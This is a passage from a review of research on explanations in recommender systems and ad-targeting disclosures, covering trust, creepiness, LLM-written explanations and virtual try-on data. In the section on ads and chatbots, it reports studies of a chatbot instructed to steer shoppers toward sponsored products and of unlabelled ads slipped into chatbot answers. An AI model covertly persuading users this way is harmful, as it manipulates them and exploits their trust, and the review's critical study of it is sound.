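The two paths add up to 0.78 points for the headset and 0.90 for the T-shirt, almost exactly the effects on trust that the paper reports. If those are total effects, the mediators account for all of them, although the paper calls the mediation partial. Transparency made people less uncomfortable, so both paths raised trust, yet the paper's discussion treats discomfort as a drawback that effectiveness outweighs. The paper contrasts the reduced discomfort with a workplace study by Yu and Li, in which more transparent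 AI made employees more uncomfortable.

For both products, participants who said they knew more about recommenders gained more from transparency. They rated their own knowledge, so this result may partly reflect confidence.

The contrast between the two systems was also much starker than most shops could produce. A 3.8-point gap in perceived transparency went with a 0.76-point gain in trust for the headset, or about 0.2 points per point of transparency. A single line under a product would probably change perceived transparency far less than a paragraph describing the whole system as open or closed.

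Changdong Chen, Allen Ding Tian and Ruochen Jiang tested explanations attached to individual products in *When Post Hoc Explanation Knocks* (2023). Ariyh's *Explain your AI recommendations*, a newsletter article for marketers, summarises their four experiments, which also used Credamo. For trainers, explanations raised people's stated likelihood of buying by 12.5% to 17.6%. For T-shirts, people who saw an explanation were 54.6% more likely to click "See more details" rather than "View other items".

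The newsletter gives these percentages without the average ratings. If participants used a 7-point scale, a 17.6% increase could mean the average rating rose from 4.0 to 4.7, not that 17.6% more people would buy. Clicking "See more details" is closer to real behaviour than a rating, but participants don't have to spend any money to do it.

According to Ariyh, explanations helped more with practical products, such as an insect-repellent candle, than with products bought for pleasure, such as a decorative candle. *When consumers need more interpretability of artificial intelligence (AI) recommendations?* (Chen and Zheng, 2024) reports a similar split in two further experiments, in which people felt a greater need to understand AI recommendations when the decision was practical. One possible reason is that an explanation can help someone predict whether a candle will keep mosquitoes away, but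 not whether they will like looking at it. The similar results for the headset and the T-shirt don't contradict this finding, because both products have practical uses and differ instead in how easily buyers can judge them beforehand.

### When transparency has no effect or backfires

In *Information Transparency and AI Recommender System*, Poirier, Sénécal and Léger (2025) studied what happens when a company is open about its AI system before people receive a recommendation. If the system used personal data and people had no control over that use, transparency could make them less inclined to use the system. If the system didn't need their personal data, transparency worked without any added control.

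In privacy calculus terms, an early message of this kind tells shoppers about a privacy risk before they have seen any benefit. "We will use your browsing history to choose a jacket" may worry a shopper, who can then act on that worry only by leaving if there is no way to turn the feature off. The result concerns intentions, and it applies more directly to notices about data use than to explanations of why a particular product was recommended.

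In another experiment, transparency made no detectable difference to people's willingness to share data. Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, showed 240 people a fictitious app that offered advice on sleep. Some read that a human expert would process their data. Others read about an AI system whose workings people could follow, with a picture of a decision tree, and the rest read about an opaque AI system, with a picture of a neural network. All of them then said how willing they would be to share 14 kinds of information, including details of their health and sex lives.

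Participants rated the decision-tree system more transparent than the opaque one, at 5.19 against 3.92 out of 7. Their average willingness to share was 5.82 with the transparent AI, 6.02 with the opaque AI and 5.85 with the human expert, with no statistically significant differences. The averages and their spread suggest that the transparent AI's effect on willingness, compared with the opaque AI, was plausibly between a fall of 0.5 points and a rise of 0.1. Any benefit was therefore probably small, although scores close to 6 were already near the top of the scale. People with stronger general privacy concerns were not significantly less willing to share, but the app didn't exist, so they had no actual data to lose.

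*From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Rong and colleagues of 97 user studies of explainable AI. In those studies, explanations generally made people feel that they understood a system better, but the effects on trust were inconsistent.

In the doctoral thesis *Is explanation the cure?*, Wang (2026) found the same pattern with film and news recommenders. The most successful explanations covered both how the system worked and why it had chosen a particular item, such as by saying that the software had compared films with the user's profile and found a 75% match. These explanations improved people's scores on questions about the system and their sense of understanding it. In the film experiment, trust rose modestly, and only when the explanation was plain text. In the news experiment, any gain in trust depended on how much participants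 already knew about AI, and those who knew little generally gained no understanding either.

Wang also tracked participants' eye movements in the film experiment. People who looked at the explanation longer understood the system better but did not trust it more. This counts against the idea that explanations fail to build trust only because people don't read them.

An explanation that helps shoppers understand a recommender without making them trust it more hasn't necessarily failed, since shoppers should trust a poor recommender less. But few of these experiments compared a good recommender with a poor one, so most can't show whether trust moved in the right direction.

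### Length, control and pictures

In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024) found that a longer explanation worked better than a short one. They had predicted the opposite, as designers often do, on the grounds that a long explanation would overwhelm people. In their first experiment, 249 people visited a mock website called FitAI, entered details of their health and fitness goals, and received a recommended plan. Some saw a 55-word explanation that listed the main factors, while others saw a 120-word version that also described the calculation. The longer version raised perceived understanding by 0.25 standard deviations and assurance, or confidence in the system, by 0.28. Both effects are small, and the 95% confidence interval for understanding ran from 0.00 to 0.50.

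The second experiment offered 235 people car insurance, with an explanation of either 53 or 398 words. Half saw the explanation automatically, and the other half had to press a button labelled "Read the explanation". The researchers expected the button to help because it let people choose when to get information.

| Average rating of own understanding | 53 words | 398 words |
|---|---|---|
| Shown automatically | 3.62 | 3.88 |
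| Shown on request | 3.64 | 3.59 |

The longer text improved understanding only when it appeared automatically, not when people had to press a button to see it. One likely reason is that some people never pressed the button, so they never saw the text. A shop that shows its reasons only after a click on "Why am I seeing this?" would probably see a similar result.

Nizette and colleagues also linked the ratings in a chain. In the first experiment, people who felt more assured thought the system more competent, those who thought it more competent were more willing to accept the service, and those more willing to accept it were more inclined to buy. Multiplying the effects along this chain (0.28 × 0.61 × 0.53 × 0.66) implies that the longer explanation would raise purchase intention by only about 0.06 standard deviations through this route. Health plans and insurance are also unusual purchases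 because customers struggle to judge their quality, and few people would read a 398-word explanation for an everyday purchase such as a T-shirt.

*Transparency Matters*, a paper in *Psychology and Marketing*, reports four experiments with 1,080 Prolific participants in total. More detailed explanations made people more inclined to follow a recommendation, even when their attention was divided. The benefit was larger for explanations of how the system reached its result than for explanations of the result itself. It was smaller when the system recommended products rather than content, which supports doubts about applying the finding to ordinary goods. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to trust and to *psychological ownership*, a feeling that something is one's own.

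Explanations had a weaker effect for products than for content. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people most want reasons for practical purchases, since content is mostly for pleasure. People may want an explanation for a recommended drill but not be much influenced by the one they get. The experiments also used different explanations and questions, which may account for the disagreement.

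Studies also disagree on whether pictures increase trust. In Wang's film experiment, adding illustrations removed the gain in trust that text alone had produced. *Visual or Textual* (Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) found that people trusted a visual explanation more than a textual one. Its 54 participants each tried both formats in a system that recommended videos and articles to students. The visual format used coloured bands, word clouds and bar charts to show how closely an item matched the topics a student had marked as difficult. The text gave the same information in sentences and percentages. Participants were also more satisfied with the visual format, but rated the two about the same on perceived control and transparency.

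The pictures in the two studies served different purposes. The coloured bands and charts conveyed the explanation itself, whereas Wang suggests that illustrations can distract readers when they only decorate the text or don't fit it well. Ul Ain and colleagues may also have compared their visuals with weak text. They developed the visual design through earlier research, then translated it into template sentences that listed one similarity score after another. Neither result shows whether a small chart would help someone choose a jacket.

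### Admitting a drawback or mentioning other people

Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025), in *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, found that people believed an explanation of a film recommendation less readily if it admitted a drawback, the reverse of what persuasion knowledge predicts. Each of the 129 participants rated eight explanations. Four gave three good points about a film, and the other four gave two good points followed by a bad one, such as graphic violence.

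| Average rating, 1–5 | Good points only | With a drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.38 | 3.02 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 2.99 |
| Transparency | 3.80 | 3.48 |
| Effectiveness | 3.44 | 3.18 |

The differences were small to medium, between 0.35 and 0.54 standard deviations. Several things besides honesty could explain them. The one-sided explanations contained an extra good point, and familiarity with the films may have influenced the ratings. The drawback also always came last, and some participants said that ending on a negative put them off. Ahmad and colleagues note that choosing a bad film has minor consequences, since the viewer can switch it off, and they cite earlier work in which people responded well to two-sided explanations of hotel recommendations. People might welcome a warning that a jacket leaks after an hour more than a warning about violence in a film, but this experiment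 didn't test that.

The ratings also show that perceived transparency may have little to do with whether an explanation is true. In the example explanations, participants read that a film's features matched those of films they had watched. The experiment used no viewing histories, so this reason was made up. Participants still gave the one-sided explanations an average of 3.80 out of 5 for "I understand why the item is recommended."

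*Tailoring explanations in conversational recommendations* (Chen, Lin and Yi, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,429 participants in total, using chatbots that recommended cameras, smartwatches and headphones. Explanations made the recommendations seem more transparent and easier to interpret, which increased trust. The experiments also compared reasons based on expert approval with reasons based on consensus among other people.

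In text chats, people shopping for pleasure preferred the consensus reasons, while people with a practical purpose had no clear preference. In voice chats, the practical shoppers preferred consensus, and those shopping for pleasure had no significant preference. People who described themselves as rational decision-makers favoured consensus throughout. A shop could reasonably try a consensus message first, but because the pattern changed between text and voice, the findings need replicating before anyone bases rules on them.

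Explanations that mention a user's friends are riskier than those that mention users in general. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Sun and colleagues with 341 users of a fitness-plan recommender. People trusted recommendations less when the explanation revealed that the system had used their social media friends' activity, and they gave privacy and identity as reasons. They preferred recommendations based on their own behaviour.

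This fits contextual integrity, because information had moved from a social network into a fitness service. It also suggests why "Your friend Sara bought this jacket" may bother readers, who wonder what Sara is learning about them, when "People like you bought this jacket" does not, since it reveals nothing about any identifiable person. A single experiment with fitness plans can't show whether the same holds for shops, but experiments on ad-targeting messages have varied the source of the data more directly.

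### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a different explanation for every customer, which would be impractical for human writers. Most of the user studies below are about films, so they offer only indirect evidence about goods.

Feng and colleagues asked 759 people in the United States which of ten popular films they had seen, then recommended others. One group saw recommendations without an explanation. The other two groups also saw explanations written by GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI. One of these groups saw generic explanations, which praised the film's plot, cast or scenes. The other saw contextual explanations, which linked the film to ones the participant had watched. Both kinds were of similar length, with a limit of 100 words.

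| Average rating, 1–7 | No explanation | Generic | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, trust and chance to give feedback | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasiveness and ease of picking | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Help in judging the film | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

The contextual explanations, which referred to the person's own history, did best on every measure. The generic ones seemed to make people less willing to watch than no explanation. But each participant rated several films, and the simplest tests didn't account for the fact that one person's ratings tend to be similar. In a second analysis that allowed for this, contextual explanations still had modest benefits, improving the first measure by 0.42 points and willingness to watch by 0.28. Their other advantages were no longer statistically significant, and neither was the harm from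 generic explanations.

Feng and colleagues recorded which films participants had watched but not whether they had liked them, so GPT-4 Turbo had to guess at their tastes and tended to treat watching as a sign of preference. A shop would have the same problem if its software wrote "Since you love waterproof trousers" to a customer who had returned a pair.

Manderlier and colleagues tested whether people prefer explanations that accurately reflect how the recommender works. Their film recommender derived five types of viewer from a large set of ratings and treated each person as a mixture of these types. It predicted a person's rating of a film by averaging the types' ratings, weighted by that person's mixture. A DeepSeek language model described and named each type, for example "The Thrill Seeker". It then wrote explanations based on the viewer types, on films the person had rated highly,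 or on both. A fourth group received no explanation. The 326 participants, all students or staff at a French-speaking university in Belgium, each judged three recommended films.

Only the explanations based on viewer types drew on the recommender's actual calculation. Yet participants rated the explanations based on their favourite films as more transparent, perhaps because these mentioned familiar titles. The researchers had also told the language model not to mention the weights given to each viewer type, so the viewer-type explanations left out the part that would have shown how the system worked. Differences between the explanations were negligible or small, and differences in trust were not statistically significant.

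Participants who saw explanations generally agreed that these made them more likely to follow the recommendation, but they did not rate the films significantly higher than participants who saw none. Liking a film is different from being willing to watch it, but Manderlier and colleagues asked only the groups with explanations whether they felt persuaded, so they had no baseline for that answer.

Feng and colleagues summarise two smaller studies that also produced mixed results. In a study of 97 participants, Lubos and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted explanations from a language model more than template sentences and were more satisfied with them. Silva and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT's generic and personalised explanations of film recommendations on 94 participants. People liked both, and personalisation made explanations seem more effective mainly when the recommended film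 was less relevant.

Some direct evidence suggests that findings about films may not apply to shopping. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Alslaity and Tran that tried the same persuasion strategies on recommendations for films and for online shopping. Most strategies worked differently in the two settings, even among people with the same personality trait. The experiments in this section also recorded only what people said they would watch, although Netflix has tested AI-written explanations on real viewers.

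### What questionnaires miss

Participants in these experiments had a reason to read the explanations, because the researchers paid them, checked their attention or asked about the text afterwards. Even so, Rosenberger and colleagues excluded 91 of their 331 participants for failing attention checks, and Feng and colleagues kept only 759 of the 1,401 people who finished their survey. The results therefore describe careful readers and don't apply to shoppers who scroll past an explanation without reading it.

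Trust also matters much less when a purchase is imagined, because a participant who says "I would buy this headset" can't receive a faulty one. *The Effects of E-Commerce Recommendation System Transparency on Consumer Trust* names this as a limitation and calls for field experiments with real purchases. Most participants saw the system only once, for a few minutes, and never found out whether its recommendations were good, so the ratings reflect first impressions.

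Three of the film studies measured trust with a single statement, and each used a different one:

- Feng and colleagues: "The text helps me to trust the recommendation."
- Manderlier and colleagues: "Thanks to the explanation, I trust the system more to recommend" films that match my tastes.
- Ahmad and colleagues: "I doubt that the system will recommend movies that I will like", with the scores reversed.

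These statements cover one recommendation, a change in trust in the whole system, and expected future enjoyment, so a person could sensibly agree with one and disagree with another. With a single statement, researchers also can't average out a careless click or a misread word across similar questions. Longer scales, such as the eight statements Ul Ain and colleagues used, reduce that problem but still measure only what people say.

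The wording of the first two statements also encourages agreement, because it suggests that the text helped. In Feng and colleagues' study, the group without explanations averaged 4.94 out of 7 on a measure that included "The text helps me to understand what the recommendation is based on." The group with generic explanations averaged 4.97, which would have seemed to show that those explanations worked if there had been no comparison group.

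People may also misjudge what influences them. Wardatzky and colleagues cite an experiment by Sofia and colleagues on music recommendations, in which participants weren't very good at predicting which kind of reason would persuade them most. This is a problem for any study in which people report whether an explanation makes them more likely to buy.

The results may not apply to shoppers in general, mainly because of who takes part in the studies. Wardatzky and colleagues searched six databases for user studies of recommendation explanations published between 2017 and 2022, and narrowed nearly 130,000 search results to 124 papers containing 158 studies. They concluded that the studies mostly covered particular kinds of people who don't necessarily represent the systems' users. Many papers also described their participants inconsistently. The studies evaluated explanations in such different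 ways that the researchers could not combine them into one estimate of how well explanations work.

More recent experiments have the same weakness. The average age in the headset and T-shirt study was 27, and about 85% of Ahmad and colleagues' participants were between 18 and 34. Feng and colleagues' participants were an exception, with an average age of 53. The participants' backgrounds matter because both the headset study and Wang's news experiment found that explanations helped people more if they knew more about the technology. If people who answer online surveys for money are unusually comfortable with computers, the average effects will overstate how much the same explanations would help everyone else.

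## Online experiments on explaining why an ad is shown

Researchers testing recommendation explanations mostly vary the length of the text or the kind of reason it gives. With ads, they have also varied the information flow that the explanation reveals, because an advertiser's data often comes from somewhere other than the page a shopper has open. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) reports a series of such experiments from 2016 and 2017. The researchers first identified which uses of data people accept, then measured how interest in an ad changed when a message beside it disclosed an accepted or an unaccepted use.

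### Which uses of data people accept

Kim and colleagues listed 30 ways in which advertisers can use personal data, mainly from what Facebook and Google offer them. For each one, 149 people rated how far they agreed that Facebook should show them ads on that basis, from 1 to 7. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for items that people tend to rate alike. They dropped seven items that fitted no clear pattern, and the rest formed two contrasts:

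- People accepted ads based on what they did on the same website (4.58 on average) more than ads based on what they did elsewhere (3.05).
- They accepted ads based on facts they had stated about themselves (4.08) more than ads based on facts the company had inferred (3.11).

Kim and colleagues compare these preferences with manners between friends. Someone trying to lose weight might tell two friends about it separately, yet object if one of them told the other. They might also object if a friend guessed it and said so, even if the guess was right.

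Even the accepted practices scored close to 4, the middle of the scale, so "acceptable" here means tolerated rather than welcome. Perception also partly determined which websites people treated as separate. When people had used their Facebook login on another company's site, they rated that data more like Facebook's own data than like data from other outside sites.

### Naming the source beside the ad

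In the second study, 449 people browsed a page of ten films. For some, the page was part of the survey, while for others it opened in a separate browser window as an outside site. The researchers told everyone that a targeted ad would follow, then showed them all the same ad for a fictitious online bookshop after a five-second pause. The ad appeared either with no message or with one saying it was based on what they had clicked "while browsing our website" or "while browsing a third-party website".

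The third study compared stated with inferred information. Its 348 participants first filled in a shopper profile with three details, such as age or relationship status, and later saw an ad for an online art gallery. Some read beside the ad that it was based on information they had stated, others that it was based on information "that we inferred about you", and one group again saw no message.

Participants in both studies rated their interest in visiting the shop and buying from it, from 1 to 7.

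| Ad | No message | Accepted source | Unaccepted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshop | 3.87 | 3.56 (same site) | 2.83 (another site) |
| Art gallery | 2.96 | 3.10 (stated) | 2.52 (inferred) |

Compared with no disclosure, disclosing an information source people did not accept reduced interest by 1.04 points for the bookshop and 0.44 for the gallery, or about 0.6 and 0.3 standard deviations. Disclosing an accepted source made no detectable difference. The averages and their spread suggest that the effect of the same-site message could have been anywhere from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.1, and that of the stated-information message from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.6. A modest benefit is possible, especially for stated information, but neither experiment found one. Kim and colleagues had expected this asymmetry, reasoning that people punish bad behaviour more readily than they reward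 good behaviour.

The bookshop study is also a fairly clean test of what contextual integrity predicts about data from another website. In a separate check, 82 people read one of the two explanations and rated how well such an ad would fit their needs. The average ratings were almost identical, 4.55 for the same site and 4.53 for the other site. Relevance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in interest, but the wording may have contributed. "Third-party" sounds unpleasant to many people, and the gallery's message didn't reveal what the company had inferred, so readers could imagine something worse than their age.

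The evidence on why interest fell is weaker. Kim and colleagues proposed that the unaccepted messages made people care more about privacy relative to personalisation. They measured this with a single question that set the two against each other, so a change in the answers could mean either that people worried more about privacy or that they lost interest in personalised ads. In the bookshop study, answers to this question did not differ significantly between the cross-site group and the group without a message. The paper also reports the same mediation coefficient (−0.17, standard error 0.08) for three different studies, which makes that number unsafe to use. The finding that interest fell doesn't depend on it, since the researchers compared the groups' ratings directly.

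### Real ads on Facebook

The fourth study used ads that people were already getting instead of invented shops. Kim and colleagues recruited 462 Facebook users and asked how much they trusted Facebook. Participants then logged in, found the first ad in their feed and opened its "Why am I seeing this?" message. The researchers excluded 48 people who didn't complete this step correctly, which left 414.

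Each ad was scored from −2 to +2 based on what participants thought its message revealed. It gained a point for mentioning activity on Facebook and another for information participants had stated, and lost a point for activity on other websites and another for inferred information. Each extra point was associated with 0.31 points more interest in the advertiser on a 7-point scale. The association was stronger among people who trusted Facebook more, and was statistically significant only among those who rated their trust above 3.56 out of 7.

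Facebook chose which ad each person saw rather than assigning ads at random, so the explanations may not have caused the difference. For example, someone who has "liked" a jacket maker's page may get an ad based on activity within Facebook. That ad would earn a point, but the person was probably interested in the company before reading any explanation. People may also have misread the explanations, since between 12% and 23% answered "I'm not sure" to each question about them.

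Everyone in this study read an explanation, so there was no comparison group without one. The results are consistent with the idea that trust determines whether an acceptable explanation helps, but they can't show that such an explanation works better than none. Kim and colleagues made that comparison separately, with real customers on two reward-programme websites.

Other research also suggests that trust matters. *Online Behavioral Advertising* (2025), a repost of a 2017 review, describes work by Bleier and Eisenbeiss in which trust in the retailer strongly influenced whether people intended to click on personalised ads. However, their work was about personalisation, not explanations of it.

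### When people like being targeted

Earlier experiments found that disclosure could make an ad more persuasive. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, argue that a targeted ad can work as a "social label" because it implies something about the person who receives it. A shopper who believes that an advertiser studied their browsing and then chose to show them an ad for hiking boots may conclude that they are the outdoor type.

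According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), one of the experiments had 188 students spend ten minutes online, mostly on sites of their choice. They all then saw the same ad for a fictitious restaurant that promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics", and rated how likely they were to buy a discount coupon for it. *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%* gives the captions and the average ratings, which were on a scale from 1 to 7:

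| Caption | Likelihood of buying the coupon |
|---|---|
| None | 3.56 |
| Targeted "based on your online activity" | 4.18 |
| Targeted "based on your demographic information" | 3.39 |

The 17% in the article's title is the rise in the average rating, not in sales. Students who read the caption about their online activity were also more likely to think the ad implied they had sophisticated tastes in food. In another experiment, an ad for an environmentally friendly product made people more likely to donate to an environmental cause, provided they believed the ad reflected their behaviour. The label had to be plausible, as ads for outdoor products had no effect on people who weren't interested in outdoor activities.

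The restaurant result seems to conflict with the bookshop result, since the students had been browsing other websites and the ad implied an inference about them. The difference arises partly because the comparison groups knew different things. Kim and colleagues told all their participants that the ad was targeted, so a message added only the source of the data. The students who saw no caption were told nothing about targeting, so the gain of 0.62 points includes the effect of learning that the ad was targeted.

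The captions also differed in how much they revealed about the flow of information. "Your online activity" leaves out who recorded the activity and how it reached the restaurant, whereas "a third-party website" draws attention to the transfer. The restaurant's slogan presented the inference as a compliment, while the gallery's visitors learned only that a company had inferred something about them. A shop might therefore do well with "Chosen from your browsing: jackets for serious hikers" and badly with "Based on what you bought at another shop", even if both messages described the same data. Only an experiment that varied the compliment and the description of the source separately could show how much each affects people's responses.

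In both papers, explanations that referred to demographic data brought no gain. This was true of the restaurant's demographic caption and of the gallery's message about details that people had entered themselves. Shaddy (2026) notes that demographic targeting is becoming more common again because stricter privacy protections have made it harder to track behaviour. UCLA Anderson Review summarises experiments in which people objected to such targeting when the trait seemed irrelevant to the product, but were more receptive when the ad gave a reason for the targeting. Such a reason explains why a product might suit a group of people, not how the advertiser obtained their data.

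### Ads that seem to come from conversations

People often suspect that their phones listen to them, though how often companies use overheard speech to choose ads is disputed. *Technically feasible, ethically questionable?* (Krause and Groeppel-Klein, published online in 2025) reports seven experiments on how people react when an ad seems to come from a spoken conversation. Their main measure was creepiness, a mixture of unease and uncertainty about what is going on, which is close to perceived intrusiveness.

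In one experiment, 359 people watched a video of a chat in which someone got an ad for a dating app after mentioning the app to a friend. Participants rated the ad creepier when the person had mentioned the app aloud near a phone (4.20 out of 7) than when they had typed it in a message (3.26). In another, 252 people imagined telling a friend about furniture they wanted and then seeing an ad for a red leather sofa. The more closely the ad matched what they had discussed, the creepier they found it.

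In the last experiment, 480 participants imagined talking in a café about a kitchen appliance and later seeing an ad for an oven. Some of them then saw an infographic explaining how devices can pick up speech and use it to choose ads. The infographic made the ad seem creepier. People who found the ad creepier liked it less, and those who liked it less were less likely to click on a link to the shop. The experiment measured actual clicks, but the evidence that the infographic affected them is this chain of associations.

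The researchers also removed people who misreported whether they had seen the infographic, which may be why the groups are uneven, with 209 people who had seen it and 271 who had not. If the people removed differed from those who stayed, the comparison is less reliable than random assignment would normally make it.

Krause and Groeppel-Klein's experiment can be read as support for an earlier prediction by Kim and colleagues that an explanation would backfire if it revealed an unacceptable information flow. A phone that listens in on a café conversation is an extreme example of such a flow. The newer experiment used a different product, a different measure and a much longer explanation. Krause and Groeppel-Klein present their result as evidence against the view, which they associate with Kim and colleagues, that transparency reduces creepiness.

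The sofa result fits poorly with the simple privacy calculus, because a better match with overheard speech was itself a sign of surveillance. However, an exploratory analysis of the oven experiment suggested that people who found the ad very practical might click on it despite finding it creepy, so usefulness may still matter.

Explanations also don't seem to easily repair the damage when targeted ads feel creepy. McCombs School of Business' *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers* describes three studies by Petrova, Malär, Hoyer and Krohmer, in which 1,800 participants saw ads for headphones and trainers. In the final experiment, the researchers tried to reduce creepiness with several remedies, including openness about data use, discounts and pictures of kittens. The discounts and kitten pictures helped somewhat, but even the best remedies did little to increase purchase intention.

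### Ads and chatbots

Shoppers now type their plans and worries into chatbots, which gives advertisers a new kind of data. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 US ChatGPT users to judge 30 short scenarios each, in which ChatGPT conversations were shared with another organisation. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. People found the sharing more appropriate if the user had given informed consent, or if the conversations had been anonymised or had identifying details removed. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or personalised advertising.

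Contextual integrity suggests that the recipient should matter, and Kim and colleagues found strong preferences about where data comes from. The results here may differ because every scenario had conversations leaving ChatGPT, and people tend not to accept data moving from one website to another. An ad that appears inside a chatbot and draws on the same conversation would not involve such a move. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and says that it keeps conversations private from advertisers (OpenAI, 2026). People might accept such an ad more readily, but the scenarios didn't include one.

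*When AI Conversations Become Advertising Data* (2026) looks at shopping more directly, though it is a survey with no random assignment. It asked 435 social-media shoppers in Jordan about an ad that seemed to match an earlier chat with an AI assistant. Disclosure was not significantly linked to lower privacy concern. Finding the ad useful was associated with a larger increase in trust among people who perceived more disclosure. Disclosure may therefore help people who already find an ad useful to trust the system, without easing privacy concerns.

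AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained no ads, labelled ads or unlabelled ads. Participants struggled to spot the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they called them manipulative and intrusive. The higher ratings therefore depended partly on participants not knowing about the ads, and a company that looked only at user ratings would have a reason to leave the labels off.

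A label may also do little to protect people from persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people, some of whom shopped with a chatbot instructed to promote certain products. With no disclosure, 61.2% chose a sponsored product. When the researchers warned people beforehand and marked the products "Sponsored", 55.5% still did. In terms of persuasion knowledge, the paper suggests that people knew from the label that somebody had paid but did not recognise the chatbot's arguments as the sales tactic.

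### Telling people that AI made the ad

A notice that AI made an ad is about the source of the ad's words or pictures, and it can apply to an ad that everyone sees. Shoppers may group this notice with an explanation of targeting as "AI in advertising", but only the explanation discloses a use of their personal data.

Le, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Saying “It's AI”*, tested disclosures of AI's part in making ads. Across four studies, people who thought an ad was clear about AI's role found its production process more credible and liked the ad more. The benefit was larger when the advertiser seemed to be responding to outside pressure than when it volunteered the information, possibly because people suspect a motive when a company volunteers something. The benefit was also larger when the ad included a sign that the company complied with regulations.

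These results show that a clear disclosure can do better than a vague one, such as Coca-Cola's "Created by Real Magic AI", but they don't show that disclosure does better than no disclosure. Le and colleagues also review earlier experiments, several of which found that revealing AI's involvement made an ad less credible or less likeable. In one experiment they review, by Wu and colleagues, people who believed AI could handle complex tasks were more willing to recommend a product or company when they learned that AI had placed the ad than when they learned that AI had created it. Findings about AI-made pictures therefore may not apply to explanations of targeting.

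Even in a conversation, telling people that they are dealing with an AI may be less informative than telling them its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 people chatted with an AI about policy issues. Some first saw a label that identified it as AI, and others saw a notice that it intended to persuade them. The notice about intent reduced persuasion. The AI label could add little, since 98% of the people who saw neither message already knew that they were talking to an AI. Political arguments differ from sales talk, but the result suggests that "Sponsored" may have had so little effect on the chatbot's customers because it discloses a payment and leaves them to work out that the advice is biased.

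### Explanations that people have to look for

These experiments may have little relevance to platforms that don't print the reason beside the ad. Facebook users have to open a panel, which, according to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), lists the advertiser's targeting choices and, since 2023, some of the user's own activity. Screenshots in NAI's *Advertising in AI Chatbots* show that in May 2026, ChatGPT users had to open a menu to reach "About this ad". Kim and colleagues accept that visible messages are uncommon, and say their experiments test how people react once they have seen one.

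The objection is right about the average effect. If one person in 50 opened the panel and reacted as the bookshop's visitors did to the third-party message, average interest in the ad would fall by 1.04 ÷ 50, or about 0.02 points, which no shop would notice. But the people who open the panel are unlikely to be typical. They may be more suspicious than most and react more strongly, or they may already know about tracking and hardly react at all. The experiments can't settle this, because the researchers showed everybody the explanation or, in the Facebook study, asked everybody to open it.

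A small icon on the ad is a compromise between a visible message and a hidden one. *Online Behavioral Advertising* cites a 2013 study by Van Noort, Smit and Voorveld in which such an icon helped people remember the brand and made the ad seem more relevant. But according to Ohio State University's account of the restaurant study, surveys suggested that few people knew what the advertising industry's icon meant. If so, the icon may reassure people without informing them.

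Researchers also can't rely on asking people whether they noticed an explanation. In the policy experiment, 79% of those who had seen the notice about persuasion remembered it at the end, but 29.5% of those who had seen no label said they had seen an AI label. If most shoppers never open an explanation, a survey could therefore greatly overestimate how many have read it.

The effects of visible messages matter most if regulators require such messages, since many more people would then see an explanation they hadn't asked for. The bookshop and gallery results suggest that advertisers who rely on other companies' data or on inferences would lose the most interest at first, while those who use only what customers do or state on the same site would lose less.

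Shoppers who aren't told why they see an ad can still form their own explanations. In a laboratory experiment by Krause and Groeppel-Klein, 40 people chose a fan by saying their choice aloud and later saw an ad for it on an iPad, with no explanation. Those who concluded that the device had listened rated the ad's creepiness 3.50 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.02 among those who did not. Participants reached these conclusions themselves, so the more suspicious among them may have given higher ratings anyway. But a platform that uses only ordinary browsing data could still lose customers who believe it does something worse, and an accurate explanation might correct that belief if they read it.

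## Explanations and data notices in augmented-reality shopping

Virtual try-on apps ask for permission to use the camera, so shoppers know it is on, whereas people who see a closely targeted ad have to guess where the data came from. But try-on shoppers can't see what the software infers from the images, where it sends them, or whether they affect which products the shop recommends.

### How a virtual try-on works

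Suppose a shopper wants to try on glasses with a phone. The software typically goes through five steps.

| Step | What the software does | Personal data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Captures a stream of images, often 30 a second | Live pictures of the face and the room behind it |
| Tracking | Finds points such as the corners of the eyes and the bridge of the nose, and updates them as the head moves | The positions of these points, which together describe the shape of the face |
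| Product model | Loads a three-dimensional model of the frames | None |
| Drawing | Turns and resizes the model to follow the head, and hides the parts that the head would cover | The points from the tracking step |
| Recommendation | Estimates the size of the face and looks for frames that fit | Measurements, possibly combined with past purchases |

For clothes, the software tracks the shoulders, elbows and hips instead. Some newer tools use generative AI to add a realistic image of a garment to a photo the shopper supplies, so they don't need live tracking.

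Recommending a size takes more information than drawing the glasses. A camera records how many pixels wide a face is, not how many millimetres:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ distance

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a face 140 mm wide spans 525 pixels at a distance of 400 mm. A doll's face half as wide would also span 525 pixels at half the distance. An app that just stretches the frames across the face doesn't need to know the face's actual size, but it can show only how the glasses look, not whether they fit.

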